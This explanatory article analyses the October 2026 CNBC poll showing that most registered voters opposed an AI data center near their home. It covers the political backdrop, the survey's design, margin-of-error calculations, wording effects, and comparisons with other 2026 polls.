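# The October 2026 CNBC poll on AI data centers near voters' homes

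## The poll and what it found

In a national CNBC poll in October 2026, 63% of registered voters opposed having an AI data center within 10 miles of their home, and 13% supported it. CNBC published the result on October 24, ten days before the midterm elections. President Donald Trump wanted many more data centers, but candidates of both parties were by then backing away from them.

### AI data centers and the dispute over them

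An AI data center is a large building or campus of computers, with its own power supply and cooling, that companies use to train and run AI systems. Training produces a system through an enormous number of calculations on text, images or other data, and running it means answering users' requests. Both require many computers. An editor at the polling company Gallup, quoted in The Washington Times (2026), wrote that the centers cover large areas of land and need a lot of electricity. Some are much larger than football stadiums and use more energy than small cities, according to *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers*, an Associated Press report by Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026).

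Developers were building so many data centers in 2026 because AI companies wanted more computing power quickly. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* called the sums involved "astronomical". Google alone had announced a $40 billion investment in Texas in November 2025. Clark and Halsey (2026), two researchers at the California Institute of Technology, described developers turning closed paper mills, aluminium smelters and glass factories into data centers, while power companies restarted mothballed nuclear plants to supply them. There was also a security argument, which the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) made in October when it said that national security would depend on data centers but the American people did not want them.

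At the White House in August, Trump said that if he were a mayor or a governor he would "absolutely want" a data center because "the jobs are enormous" and so are the taxes. He had also presented the centers as necessary for winning the AI race against China. He gave some ground on electricity bills. Bedayn and colleagues reported that he had called it "only fair" for the companies to pay their own costs and had persuaded large technology companies to sign a voluntary pledge to shield consumers from higher bills. He was also pushing to make it easier for the companies to build their own power plants.

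Trump then took a harder tone, calling towns that did not want data centers "backwards and poor" in a social media post, according to Shivaram's (2026) NPR report, *Trump's pro-data center stance is putting pressure on Republicans ahead of midterms*. He has also said that developers should compensate communities and supply their own electricity, according to *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*, an account of the CNBC poll by the Ukrainian news site UA.News. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, made a similar argument about jobs, investment and tax revenue, and said that operators intend to pay for the energy they use.

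Few candidates in close races wanted to repeat any of this. Gallup had already found in the spring that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their local area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Ohio, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned in a memo that data centers could cost Senator Jon Husted his seat, while his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran advertisements calling him the "face of data centers in Ohio". Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had celebrated the Google investment, now said that AI companies deserved the backlash and imposed a moratorium on new development. Trump called Abbott's reversal a mistake. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had also become more critical of data centers.

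Candidates' positions on data centers were not always clear-cut. Tom Tiffany, whom Trump had endorsed for governor of Wisconsin, attacked his opponent as "Data Center David Crowley", but Tiffany had himself voted for a bill to speed up data center construction. Neither man supported a moratorium.

### The survey behind the figure

The data center question was part of the October wave of CNBC's All-America Economic Survey. CNBC has commissioned the survey from Hart Research Associates and Public Opinion Strategies since 2006, and Public Opinion Strategies describes it as a quarterly study of how Americans see prices, wages, home values and the stock market. UA.News does not name the survey in its account of the data center result, but its details match those in a CNBC article about the All-America survey, *How the president lost the coalition that put him in the White House* (2026), which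 the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan reprinted. Both give the same two firms, interviews on October 14–18, a sample of 1,000 registered voters and a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points.

Hart is a Democratic polling firm and Public Opinion Strategies a Republican one, so neither party can easily dismiss an unwelcome result as the other's propaganda. The Republican firm does report results that are unwelcome to its own side. The same October survey found voters pessimistic about the economy and its outlook. EconoTimes' *Trump’s Economic Approval Falls to 34% in CNBC Poll Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Micah Roberts of Public Opinion Strategies said Republicans had soured, not Democrats or independents. It also reports that 35% of Republicans were pessimistic, six points more than in July. Pairing the firms guards against a partisan slant in how pollsters write and read the questions,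 but not against an unlucky sample or wording that both firms think is fair but that still pushes people toward one answer.

In October 2026, CNBC's pollsters reported results among registered voters, as they had in the election-year Octobers of 2016, 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024. The October 2025 survey covered 1,000 adults, of whom 80% were registered to vote and 19% were not (CNBC, 2025). The 63% is therefore a share of people who could vote in the midterms, and it leaves out about a fifth of adults.

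Only about half of the 1,000 respondents were asked the data center question. Pollsters often split a sample randomly in two so they can cover more subjects without making each interview longer. In October 2025, for example, one half answered a question about putting off medical treatment because of its cost, and the other half answered one about holiday shopping. Asking fewer people widens the margin of error, which UA.News gives as 4.38 points for the data center question.

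Most of the survey covered subjects other than AI. Among respondents, 80% rated the economy fair or poor, and 57% named the cost of food, gasoline or housing as their top concern. They preferred a Democratic-controlled Congress by 52% to 45%, a seven-point lead. The lead was four points in the July wave, according to InvestmentNews' *Economic pessimism deepens ahead of midterms as affordability pressures persist* (2026).

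### The results

Two accounts of CNBC's article include the AI results. UA.News summarized the results at some length. *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), from the American politics site Political Wire, quoted two passages from the article. The two accounts agree on every figure they both give. Of the two, only UA.News gives figures for all voters' views on pausing AI development and for which party voters trust on data centers.

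In the table, Republicans "with leaners" include people who claim no party at first but say they lean Republican when pressed. MAGA supporters are respondents who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. The last column, calculated by subtraction, shows the share of each group that gave another answer or none.

| Question | Group | Answers | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center within 10 miles of home | All registered voters | 63% oppose, 13% support | 24% |
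| | Democrats | 80% oppose, 4% support | 16% |
| | Republicans, with leaners | 24% support | not known |
| | MAGA supporters | 40% oppose, 29% support | 31% |
| Development of advanced AI systems | All registered voters | 52% pause until Congress adopts safety rules, 32% continue | 16% |
| | MAGA supporters | 27% pause, nearly 55% continue | about 18% |
| Party trusted more on data center expansion | All registered voters | 32% Democrats, 24% Republicans, 27% neither | 17% |

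Opponents of a nearby data center outnumber supporters by almost five to one, and by twenty to one among Democrats. Even among MAGA supporters, opponents lead by 11 points, though almost a third took neither side.

The table has no figure for Republican opposition and no data on independents, but the overall and Democratic figures suggest that roughly half of the respondents who were not Democrats also opposed a data center near home. Democrats were 38% of adults in the October 2025 wave, counting leaners. If they made up 40% of the people who heard this question, their 80% opposition accounts for 32 of the 63 points of overall opposition. The other 31 points must come from the remaining 60% of respondents, about 52% of whom were therefore opposed. That figure drops to 49% if the Democratic share was 45%, and rises if the share was below 40%.

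Many voters viewed AI development differently from a data center near home. Nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI, but only 29% would support a data center within 10 miles. At least a quarter of the group therefore wanted development to continue but did not support a center near home, though some of them may have been neutral rather than opposed. The "continue" answer is a little unclear. For MAGA supporters, both accounts describe it as continuing while Congress works on regulation, but for voters as a whole, UA.News describes it as continuing so as not to fall behind China. It may have been a single answer that included both ideas, in which case some people chose it with China in mind and others with the coming rules in mind.

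Democrats led Republicans by eight points in voters' trust on data center expansion. Many respondents may simply have named their usual party, since the same group preferred a Democratic Congress by seven points. More voters chose neither party than chose the Republicans.

### What the published accounts leave out

UA.News and Political Wire paraphrase the data center question instead of quoting it. Both mention the 10 miles, but neither says whether the pollsters first explained what an AI data center is, or mentioned jobs or electricity bills. They also do not separate strong opposition from mild, so a voter who would fight a project at a town meeting and one who would merely prefer it elsewhere both count toward the 63%.

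They also do not explain how the remaining 24% answered. In the October 2025 poll, 4% were unsure when asked whether they approved of Trump's performance, a question that offered no neutral answer. When asked whether the government should own part of private companies, a question that expressly allowed people to have no opinion, 31% chose that option. The 24% is much closer to the second result, so the most likely explanation is that the 2026 question also offered a neutral answer, though its form is unknown.

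The order of the questions is also missing, and it could matter because the subject is so closely tied to Trump. In the October 2025 poll, the first question after the background items was whether respondents approved of the job he was doing. If the 2026 interviews began the same way, respondents rated the president before they answered questions about the data centers he was promoting. It is impossible to tell whether this affected their answers without the questionnaire.

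The accounts also omit how the pollsters reached people. In 2025 they used landlines, cellphones and text messages, and CNBC probably used the same mix in 2026. The method matters because people can answer differently when they read a question on a screen than when they talk to an interviewer.

Last, the subgroup sizes are missing. In October 2025, 28% of adults called themselves MAGA supporters. If the share was similar a year later, a half-sample of 500 included about 140 MAGA supporters, and the 29% of them who would support a data center near home were about 40 people.

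## How exact the 63% is

The 63% is an estimate for all US registered voters, based on the answers of about 500 of them. A different 500 voters would have given a slightly different figure.

### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

A poll of adults covers everyone aged 18 or over. Registered voters are those on the electoral roll, whether or not they vote, and likely voters are those a pollster judges likely to vote in the coming election. The groups differ a lot in size. In July 2026, Marquette Law School (2026) interviewed nearly 1,080 adults, of whom 886 were registered voters and 573 were likely voters.

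A sample of registered voters is also older and better educated than a sample of adults. In the Marquette sample, 92% of people aged 60 and over were registered, compared with 75% of people under 30 and 59% of people who had not finished high school.

Pollsters have two ways to find out who is registered. For a March 2026 poll, Fox News (2026) drew names at random from a national voter file, a list compiled from the electoral rolls. In October 2025, CNBC's pollsters asked people whether they were registered, which probably lets in a few unregistered people who are mistaken or embarrassed to say no. CNBC's October 2026 poll may have used either method.

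Likely voters are harder to identify, because nobody knows before an election who will vote. For *Survey of U.S. Likely Voters*, Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo (2026) asked people how closely they followed news about candidates, how often they voted in midterms and how likely they were to vote in November. They then gave slightly more weight to the likelier voters. Other pollsters rely on records of who voted in the past.

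The choice of which respondents to count as voters can move a result by several points. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) describes a poll of adults that he weighted to match Trump's 1.5-point win in 2024. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026, Kamala Harris had won by 5.2 points. Polls in the last three weeks before the election put Democrats ahead by about 9 points, but they led the national House vote by about 14. Morris attributes most of that miss to likely-voter models, especially those that relied most on past voting.

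CNBC's pollsters avoided this guesswork by reporting on registered voters. Estimating who would vote would probably have changed the data center result little. The 2024 margin shifts almost 7 points toward Harris between all of Morris's adults and his definite voters, which is equivalent to replacing about 3% of the sample, all Trump voters, with Harris voters. Opposition to a nearby data center was 80% among Democrats and roughly 52% among everyone else, so a swap of that size would raise the 63% by about one point. The effect could be larger if regular voters differ from other people in ways that party does not capture, such as home ownership.

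### The margin of error

The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for the chance of who ended up in the sample. For a share p of n randomly chosen people, the usual formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error follows from scoring each respondent 1 if they oppose a data center and 0 if they do not. If a share p of all registered voters is opposed, the score of one randomly chosen voter has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which measures how far the sample's share typically falls from the true one. In about 95% of samples, the two shares differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, which is why pollsters speak of 95% confidence. The total number of voters hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

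Pollsters usually give one margin of error for a whole poll. They calculate it at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p), and therefore the margin, is largest. Solving the formula for the sample size at that value gives n = 0.9604/margin². The 4.38-point margin that UA.News reports for the data center question then implies 501 respondents, and the 3.1-point margin for the full survey implies 999. CNBC's October 2025 results document gives the same 4.38-point margin for half-samples of exactly 500.

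At 63% the margin is a little narrower than the reported one:

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37/500) = 4.2 points

If chance was the only source of error, between 59% and 67% of registered voters would probably have answered "oppose". For the 13% in support, the margin of error is 2.9 points, so the range is about 10% to 16%.

The 50-point gap between the two sides needs its own formula, because the shares come from the same people and nobody can be on both sides. Score opponents +1, supporters −1 and everyone else 0. The average score is the gap between the two shares. The average squared score is their sum, because both +1 and −1 have a square of 1. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average, so for shares p₁ and p₂:

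margin of the gap = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

With 63% opposed, 13% in favor and 500 respondents, the margin of error on the opponents' lead is 6.3 points at 95% confidence. Opponents therefore lead by about 44 to 56 points, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

### Half-samples

The pollsters asked only half of the sample this question, which raised its margin of error by a factor of the square root of two, from 3.1 points to 4.4. Splitting a sample saves interview time and also lets pollsters test the effect of wording. If the halves hear different wordings, any difference in their answers must come from the wording or from chance.

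Hart and Public Opinion Strategies did something similar for NBC News (2026) in March. They asked half of the registered voters surveyed which party would better protect constitutional rights, and the other half which would better protect democracy. Democrats led by 7 points on constitutional rights and by 11 on democracy. The four-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error for comparing two such leads is about 11 points.

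The split has to be random. Pew Research Center's (2026) questionnaire for a July 2026 survey includes instructions to assign each person at random to one of two forms and to weight the answers within each form, which lets each half represent the whole population.

### Weighting and the design effect

Weighting means counting some respondents more heavily than others so the sample matches the population in age, education and other traits. If too few young people answer, each young respondent counts for more than one person. This corrects the mix but makes the result depend more on a few people's answers, which increases the margin of error.

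The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method raise a poll's variance above that of a simple random sample. The margin of error grows by the square root of this factor. With a design effect of 1.3, the margin for the 63% is 4.2 × √1.3, or 4.8 points, and the 500 respondents give only as much precision as a simple random sample of about 385. The margin for the 50-point gap rises from 6.3 to 7.1 points.

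The margins for the CNBC poll fit a design effect of exactly 1, meaning no allowance for weighting. The 1.3 is an assumption, but other polls suggest it is reasonable. Cluverius and Castro-Cornejo give an adjusted margin of 3.84 points for 1,000 likely voters, which implies a design effect of about 1.5. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, gave 3.8 points for 1,117 adults in May 2026, which implies about 1.7. Ipsos (2026) gave 2.8 points for 1,271 adults in the same month, which implies a design effect close to 1. Polls of similar size can have quite different published margins partly because some pollsters allow more for weighting. At a design effect of 1.7, the margin for CNBC's 63% would be 5.5 points.

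### MAGA supporters and the parties

Even MAGA supporters opposed a nearby data center, by 40% to 29%. This is the poll's most striking result, but also one of its least certain. The subgroup's size was not published, so its margin of error has to be calculated from an assumed number of MAGA supporters.

If the sample included 100 MAGA supporters, the margin of error on the 11-point gap would be about 16 points, so the true result could be anything from a 27-point lead for opponents to a 5-point lead for supporters. A better guess is 150, because 30% of registered voters in the March NBC poll considered themselves MAGA supporters. The margin would still be 13 points. If MAGA supporters were evenly divided, about one in ten samples of 150 would show a gap of at least 11 points either way.

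The pollsters would have needed about 215 MAGA supporters to distinguish the gap from zero, or 280 with a design effect of 1.3. Half the sample almost certainly included fewer. The full sample of 1,000 would have included about 300, enough for a margin of error on the gap of 9 points, or just under 11 with the design effect. By asking only half of the respondents, the pollsters probably lost the chance to establish which side was ahead among Trump's most committed supporters.

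Other findings about the group are more certain. With 150 respondents, the 29% support for a data center near home has a margin of error of 7 points, so support was almost certainly well below half. Nearly 55% wanted AI development to continue, about 26 points more than supported a data center near home. That gap is also too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 11 points if different people answered the two questions.

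The party figures come from somewhat larger groups. In the March poll, Democrats and Republicans each made up 42% of registered voters, counting leaners. In a half-sample of 500, that would be about 210 each. The margin of error on the 80% of Democrats opposed would be 5.4 points, or 6.4 if CNBC counted only the roughly 150 who call themselves Democrats without prompting. Either way, a very large majority of Democrats was opposed.

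For the 24% of Republicans who would support a data center near home, the margin of error is 5.8 points before any design effect from weighting. AP-NORC's May poll had a margin of 5.9 points for 412 Republicans, which implies a design effect of about 1.5. If CNBC's poll had the same design effect, its margin for Republicans would be about 7 points, and support among them could be as low as 17% or as high as 31%.

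### What the margin leaves out

All these margins assume that the pollsters reached a random set of voters and got an answer from each. But most people never answer. AP-NORC (2026) reported an overall response rate of 7.4% for its July 2026 poll. About a quarter of the people it tried to recruit had joined its panel, and about 30% of the panel members it invited completed the survey.

Telephone polls often do worse. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examined a 2024 New York Times/Siena poll whose callers tried more than 113,000 voters to get 1,532 interviews, a response rate of about 1.4%. Its stated margin was 2.8 points. Dominitz and Manski propose a "total margin of error" that also allows for the people who did not answer. If r is the response rate and a pollster knows nothing at all about those people's views, the total margin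 is:

½ × √(r²/n + (1 − r)²)

If pollsters knew nothing about the people who don't respond, the margin of error at a response rate of 1.4% would be about 49 points, whatever the sample size. This is the extreme case, because they do know something, but it shows how much a poll's accuracy depends on the assumption that people who answer resemble people who don't.

Weighting helps if, for example, young people or people without a degree refuse more often, but it does not correct for differences in opinion between the young people without a degree who answer and those who refuse. With a response rate of a few percent at most, true opposition would be 50% rather than the CNBC poll's 63% only if nonrespondents were about 13 points less opposed than respondents, even after weighting. A difference that large seems unlikely, but pollsters cannot check it directly because there is no official count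 of views on data centers.

An excess of Democrats in the sample could not explain the result either. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) found that Democratic supporters were more likely than others to take preelection surveys that year. But even if Democrats were overrepresented by 5 percentage points in CNBC's weighted sample, that would raise the share opposed by only 1.4 points, because opposition was 28 points higher among Democrats than among other voters.

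The wording of the question can also push answers up or down, and a larger sample does nothing to reduce that error.

### How far polls miss in practice

Elections are the only regular test of the combined size of these errors. Strength In Numbers' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 with the election results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, whereas chance alone would produce 5%. An earlier study of more than 4,000 polls found average errors about twice as large as the stated margins implied, according to Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). One expert quoted in that article tells students to at least double any margin of error they see.

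Polls missed again in the November 2026 midterms. Pew Research Center compared polling averages with the results of 27 races for governor and the Senate, and found that polls understated the Democratic margin by about 4 points on average, and by 8 to 9 points in Texas and Georgia. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five organizations' final polls in close Senate races and found average errors from 2.10 points for New York Times/Siena to 7.15 for Emerson.

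Chance errors largely cancel out when many polls are averaged. If the average is still 4 points off, and usually in the same direction, the error has some other cause. This is true even though 4 points is less than the 6-point margin of error on a candidate's lead in a single poll of 1,000 people. The direction of the error is not predictable. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a report by the American pollsters' association, found that polls had overstated Democratic margins by 4.6 points in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024.

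These figures are only a rough guide to the data center question. A 4-point error on a lead usually means an error of about 2 points on each candidate's share, and some of the 2026 error came from guessing who would vote, which CNBC's pollsters did not have to do. But many voters may never have thought about a data center before the interviewer mentioned one, whereas they know the candidates' names and have often made up their minds. Doubling the margin of error is a sensible precaution, which puts opposition between about 55% and 71%.

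### Which claims hold up

The table compares the poll's main claims with their margins of error, calculated by assuming 500 respondents for each question, including 150 MAGA supporters and 210 Democrats. More people may have answered the questions on pausing AI and on trust in the parties, which would make the margins for those questions narrower.

| Claim | Difference (points) | Margin | Doubled margin | Result |
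|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most voters oppose a data center near home (63% against half) | 13 | 4.2 | 8.5 | Holds |
| Opponents outnumber supporters (63% to 13%) | 50 | 6.3 | 12.5 | Holds |
| Most Democrats oppose one (80% against half) | 30 | 5.4 | 10.8 | Holds |
| More MAGA supporters oppose than support one (40% to 29%) | 11 | 13.2 | 26.4 | Uncertain |
| Fewer than half of MAGA supporters support one (29% against half) | 21 | 7.3 | 14.5 | Holds |
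| More voters would pause AI development than continue it (52% to 32%) | 20 | 7.8 | 15.7 | Holds |
| Most voters would pause it (52% against half) | 2 | 4.4 | 8.8 | Uncertain |
| Voters trust Democrats more than Republicans on data centers (32% to 24%) | 8 | 6.5 | 13.0 | Holds only at the stated margin |
| More voters trust neither party than trust Republicans (27% to 24%) | 3 | 6.3 | 12.5 | Uncertain |

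The Democrats' lead on trust would be slightly less than twice the margin of error even if all 1,000 respondents had answered. The 52% who would pause AI development clearly outnumber those who would continue it, but the true share may not be a majority.

The margin also matters when comparing the 63% with other polls. Even if a poll of 1,000 voters had used exactly the same question, its result could easily differ from the 63% by up to about five points by chance alone.

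## How question wording changes the share opposed

The share of Americans who opposed a nearby data center ranged from 28% to 75% across national polls in 2026. Opinion changed during the year, but the pollsters also described data centers differently and offered different answer choices. Pollsters who asked the same question more than once in 2026 found opposition rising, even though CNBC's October figure was eight points lower than the 71% Gallup found in March.

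### Middle options

The most likely explanation is the 24% of CNBC's respondents who neither supported nor opposed a data center near home. A middle option is an answer between the two sides, such as "neither support nor oppose". "No opinion" and "not sure" are for people who have no view, but in practice the groups overlap. Some voters who pick "neither" may be torn between jobs and electricity bills, and some may want to know who would pay for the power lines. Others do not care, or have never thought about it and would rather not admit that.

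CNBC's 24% probably includes all of these people. It is close to the 25% of registered voters who chose "neither" when Ipsos (2026) asked in late June about a data center within 10 miles. In that poll, 61% opposed it and 11% supported it.

Most people pick a side when a poll offers no middle option. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", according to Jones, and only about 2% of people gave none of them. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center also asked adults about data centers "in your area", but it offered "neither" as an answer, and 30% chose it (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its interviews ran from February 17 to March 20, a period that includes all of Gallup's. In the Annenberg survey, 49% were opposed, 22 points fewer than in Gallup's poll. Support was also lower, at 21% compared with 27%.

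Opponents outnumbered supporters by a similar ratio in both polls, 2.6 to 1 in Gallup's and 2.3 to 1 in Annenberg's. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described the same pattern in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). When they offered a middle option to only half of a sample, many more people in that half chose it, but the balance between the two sides usually changed little.

The middle option probably does not explain the whole gap. Gallup found 48% strongly opposed and Annenberg only 31%, and few people who strongly oppose a data center would choose "neither" just because it was offered. Gallup also told people that the data center would support AI, and Annenberg did not. Earlier questions in each survey may also have affected the answers.

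The *Data Center Opinion Project*, a later survey by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, falls between the two. It used nearly the same wording as Gallup but added "No opinion" to the list of answers. About 65% of more than 3,200 adults were opposed, and fewer than one in five were in favor. The institute began its surveys in June, when opposition was already higher than in March, so offering "No opinion" may have lowered the share opposed by more than the six-point difference from Gallup.

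### Answers without a settled view

Some poll respondents give opinions on subjects they have never considered. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a nonexistent "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964, based on repeated interviews with the same people, that many survey answers change almost at random because the respondents have no real opinion.

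In a May poll for Napolitan News Service (2026), RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether they knew what a data center was, and 28% said no or were not sure. The pollsters then described one in a sentence and asked whether people would favor or oppose it in their community. Only 11% were not sure. So at least 17% of the sample took a side without having said they knew what a data center was, and they probably relied heavily on the description.

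Pollsters can screen out some of these answers by first asking what people have heard, as Pew Research Center (2026) did in January. A quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centers, and Pew asked only the others whether the centers were mostly good or bad for things such as the environment, energy costs and jobs. This measures opinions people have already formed more accurately but represents the whole electorate less well, because people who have heard nothing can still vote.

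The Annenberg survey also gives a measure of how settled people's views are, because 1,241 people answered the data center question in both the spring and the summer of 2026. The correlation between their two answers was 0.55. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same positions relative to one another, even if the whole group had become more opposed. At 0.55, spring answers account for only about 30% of the variation in summer answers (0.55² ≈ 0.30), so many people had evidently changed their minds by different amounts or in different directions.

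Views on data centers were still far from random, and only a little less stable than answers to two other questions about AI. The correlation was only 0.66 for how often people used AI, which is a question about their own behavior, and 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country.

### The national polls compared

The lowest opposition in the table below comes from a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs. It found 34% opposed to a data center near home and 38% in support, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. The highest comes from Heatmap Pro, the data service of a climate news site. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that 75% of registered voters in Heatmap Pro's August poll were opposed. If the reported shares are percentages of all voters polled, more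 than six in ten of those opponents were strongly opposed.

Several polls fall in between. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found half of Americans opposed to a data center within three miles of home in October. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* reports an August poll by the research firm Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, in which 46% opposed a data center in their community and 26% supported one. Ipsos (2026) found 57% opposed and 14% in support in an early June poll for Reuters. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found 65% opposed in April.

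The accounts of the Heatmap poll do not give total support, but it can be estimated. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that opponents led by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. If Republicans and Democrats each made up 42% of the sample, as in NBC's March poll, the overall lead was about 60 points and support was about 15%.

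The last column of the table shows opponents as a share of the people who took a side.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Population | Place | Neutral answer | Opposed | In support | Opposed, of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Feb. 17–March 20 | Adults | "in your area" | "Neither", 30% | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | "in your area" | Not offered | 71% | 27% | 72% |
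| Change Research | April 3–7 | Registered voters | Local area | Unknown | 65% | 25–26% | 72% |
| Napolitan | May 5–6 | Registered voters | "in your community" | "Not sure", 11% | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Milltown Partners | May 10–20 | Registered voters | Near home | Unknown | 34% | 38% | 47% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | June 3–8 | Adults | "within your community" | "Neither", 28% | 57% | 14% | 80% |
| ITIF/Public First | Aug. 8–12 | Adults | In their community | Unknown | 46% | 26% | 64% |
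| Heatmap | Aug. 8–13 | Registered voters | Near where they live | Unknown | 75% | About 15% | About 83% |
| CNBC | Oct. 14–18 | Registered voters | Within 10 miles of home | Unknown | 63% | 13% | 83% |
| Politico | October | Adults | Within three miles of home | Unknown | 50% | Unknown | Unknown |

### Counting only people who took a side

The conversion in the last column is:

opponents' share = opposed / (opposed + in support)

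For CNBC, this gives 63/(63 + 13) = 63/76, or 83%. For Gallup it gives 71/98, or 72%, and for Milltown 34/72, or 47%.

Converting the results to count only people who took a side largely removes the effect of letting people stay neutral. The original figures for opposition in the spring polls from Annenberg, Gallup and Change Research are up to 22 points apart, but the converted figures are all between 70% and 72%. In the summer and fall polls from Reuters/Ipsos, Heatmap and CNBC, the original figures range from 57% to 75%, and the converted figures are between 80% and 83%. Gallup's original figure was higher than CNBC's because many more people in CNBC's poll took neither side. Among people who took a side, the share opposed was higher in CNBC's October poll than in Gallup's March poll.

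However, the conversion cannot show which side neutral people would choose if they had to. Leaving them out amounts to assuming they would split the same way as everyone else. If all of CNBC's respondents had taken a side, opposition could have been anywhere from 63% to 87%, a range of 24 points. To match Gallup's result exactly, 8 of those points would have had to go to opposition and 14 to support, with 2 left on neither side. That is possible, because neutral people may be less hostile to data centers than people who already have a view.

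The converted figure, 83%, is also easy to misread as the share of all voters who oppose a data center near home. CNBC found that share to be 63%, which is the better figure for judging whether opponents are a majority of all voters.

The conversion also does not correct for differences in samples or in how pollsters describe a data center. Milltown's result stays low at 47%. Chance cannot explain this, because the firm interviewed 6,872 voters and gave a margin of error of 3 points. It recruited them from online panels and interviewed extra people in five states with data center projects. Its summary, Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* (2026), advertises "the messages most likely to move public opinion" but omits the question wording. The firm works for AI labs, which does not prove that its question was slanted, but the result is hard to rely on without the wording.

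Support in the Milltown poll may also have been weak. Although 38% would support a data center near home, only 16% opposed a temporary ban on building new ones, and 49% supported the ban. More than half of those who would support a data center nearby therefore did not oppose the ban.

A polling firm's results can also be consistently higher or lower than other firms', which pollsters call a house effect. Public First, which conducted the ITIF poll, may have one. It also conducted Politico's July poll, which found 41% opposed to a data center within three miles and 24% in support, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). That converts to 63% opposed among those who took a side, almost the same as the 64% in the ITIF poll a month later. The Reuters/Ipsos, Annenberg and Heatmap polls that summer gave between 80% and 83%. But Rasmussen, another polling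 firm, also found less opposition. Its June results, in Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers*, convert to 57%.

The cause could be how Public First recruits people or how it asks its questions. In the ITIF poll, for example, people rated a data center as one of ten kinds of development, including housing, roads and power plants. Online polling alone cannot explain the low opposition. The ITIF, Napolitan and Milltown polls were all online and found low opposition, but Change Research and Heatmap's pollster also polled online and found high opposition.

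### Mentioning AI and describing the building

CNBC asked about an "AI data center", and people who dislike AI might react to the term "AI" more than to the building. Change Research tested this in April by showing each of 2,702 registered voters one of two descriptions. One mentioned technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)", while the other described facilities that store information and process data.

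Mentioning AI slightly increased opposition to building data centers across the country, from 51% to 55%, and reduced support from 37% to 35%. If each version of the question went to half of the sample, the margin of error on the four-point increase in opposition is about 3.8 points, or 4.0 after allowing for the survey's design effect. The increase is therefore barely large enough to rule out chance.

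The effect of mentioning AI almost disappeared when the question was about data centers closer to home. Whether or not the question mentioned AI, about 65% opposed a data center in their local area, and 73% to 74% opposed one on property near their home. If the same holds for CNBC's question, mentioning AI added very little to the 63% opposed. Location made a much bigger difference, since opposition was about 20 points higher near home than for the country as a whole.

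The Change Research test compares a mention of AI with a bland technical description. Naming a familiar, useful purpose can have a larger effect. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports that a majority of adults in its survey supported building more data centers in America for online banking or video streaming, but fewer supported building them to train AI models.

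Ipsos' two June polls show a similar pattern. In early June, the pollsters explained that data centers run AI, streaming, cloud storage and other services, then asked about building new ones in the United States, and support was 21%. Two weeks later they asked the same question without the explanation, and support was 16%. Opposition hardly changed, at 44% and 45%. The five-point drop in support is about twice its margin of error, so it was probably not due to chance, although opinion could also have shifted in those two weeks.

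The Napolitan poll used the most favorable description, in which a data center houses the computers behind high-speed internet, used for remote work, education, telehealth, streaming and smartphones. It did not mention AI, electricity or water. 49% favored a data center in their community and 40% opposed one. A month earlier, Change Research had found 65% opposed to one in the local area. The description probably explains a good part of that 25-point gap, but the polls also used different samples, so it is impossible to say how much.

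A question that mentions AI can still encourage support for data centers. Before asking about a data center in the respondent's community, Rasmussen told people in June that the industry was building data centers "needed to meet the demand driven by artificial intelligence systems" (Rasmussen Reports, *Questions*, 2026). The word "needed" gives people a reason to say yes, although "massive", also in the introduction, may push them the other way. Support was 39%, compared with 14% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month.

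### Whether opposition grew

The polls in which the same organization repeated its question all show opposition rising. Comparing these polls is a safer way to measure change than comparing different pollsters' figures, which differ in wording as well as date.

| Series | Place | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
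| Change Research | Near home | 40% (March 2025), 64% (December 2025), 73–74% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap | Near home | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), 71% (about May 2026), 75% (August 2026) |
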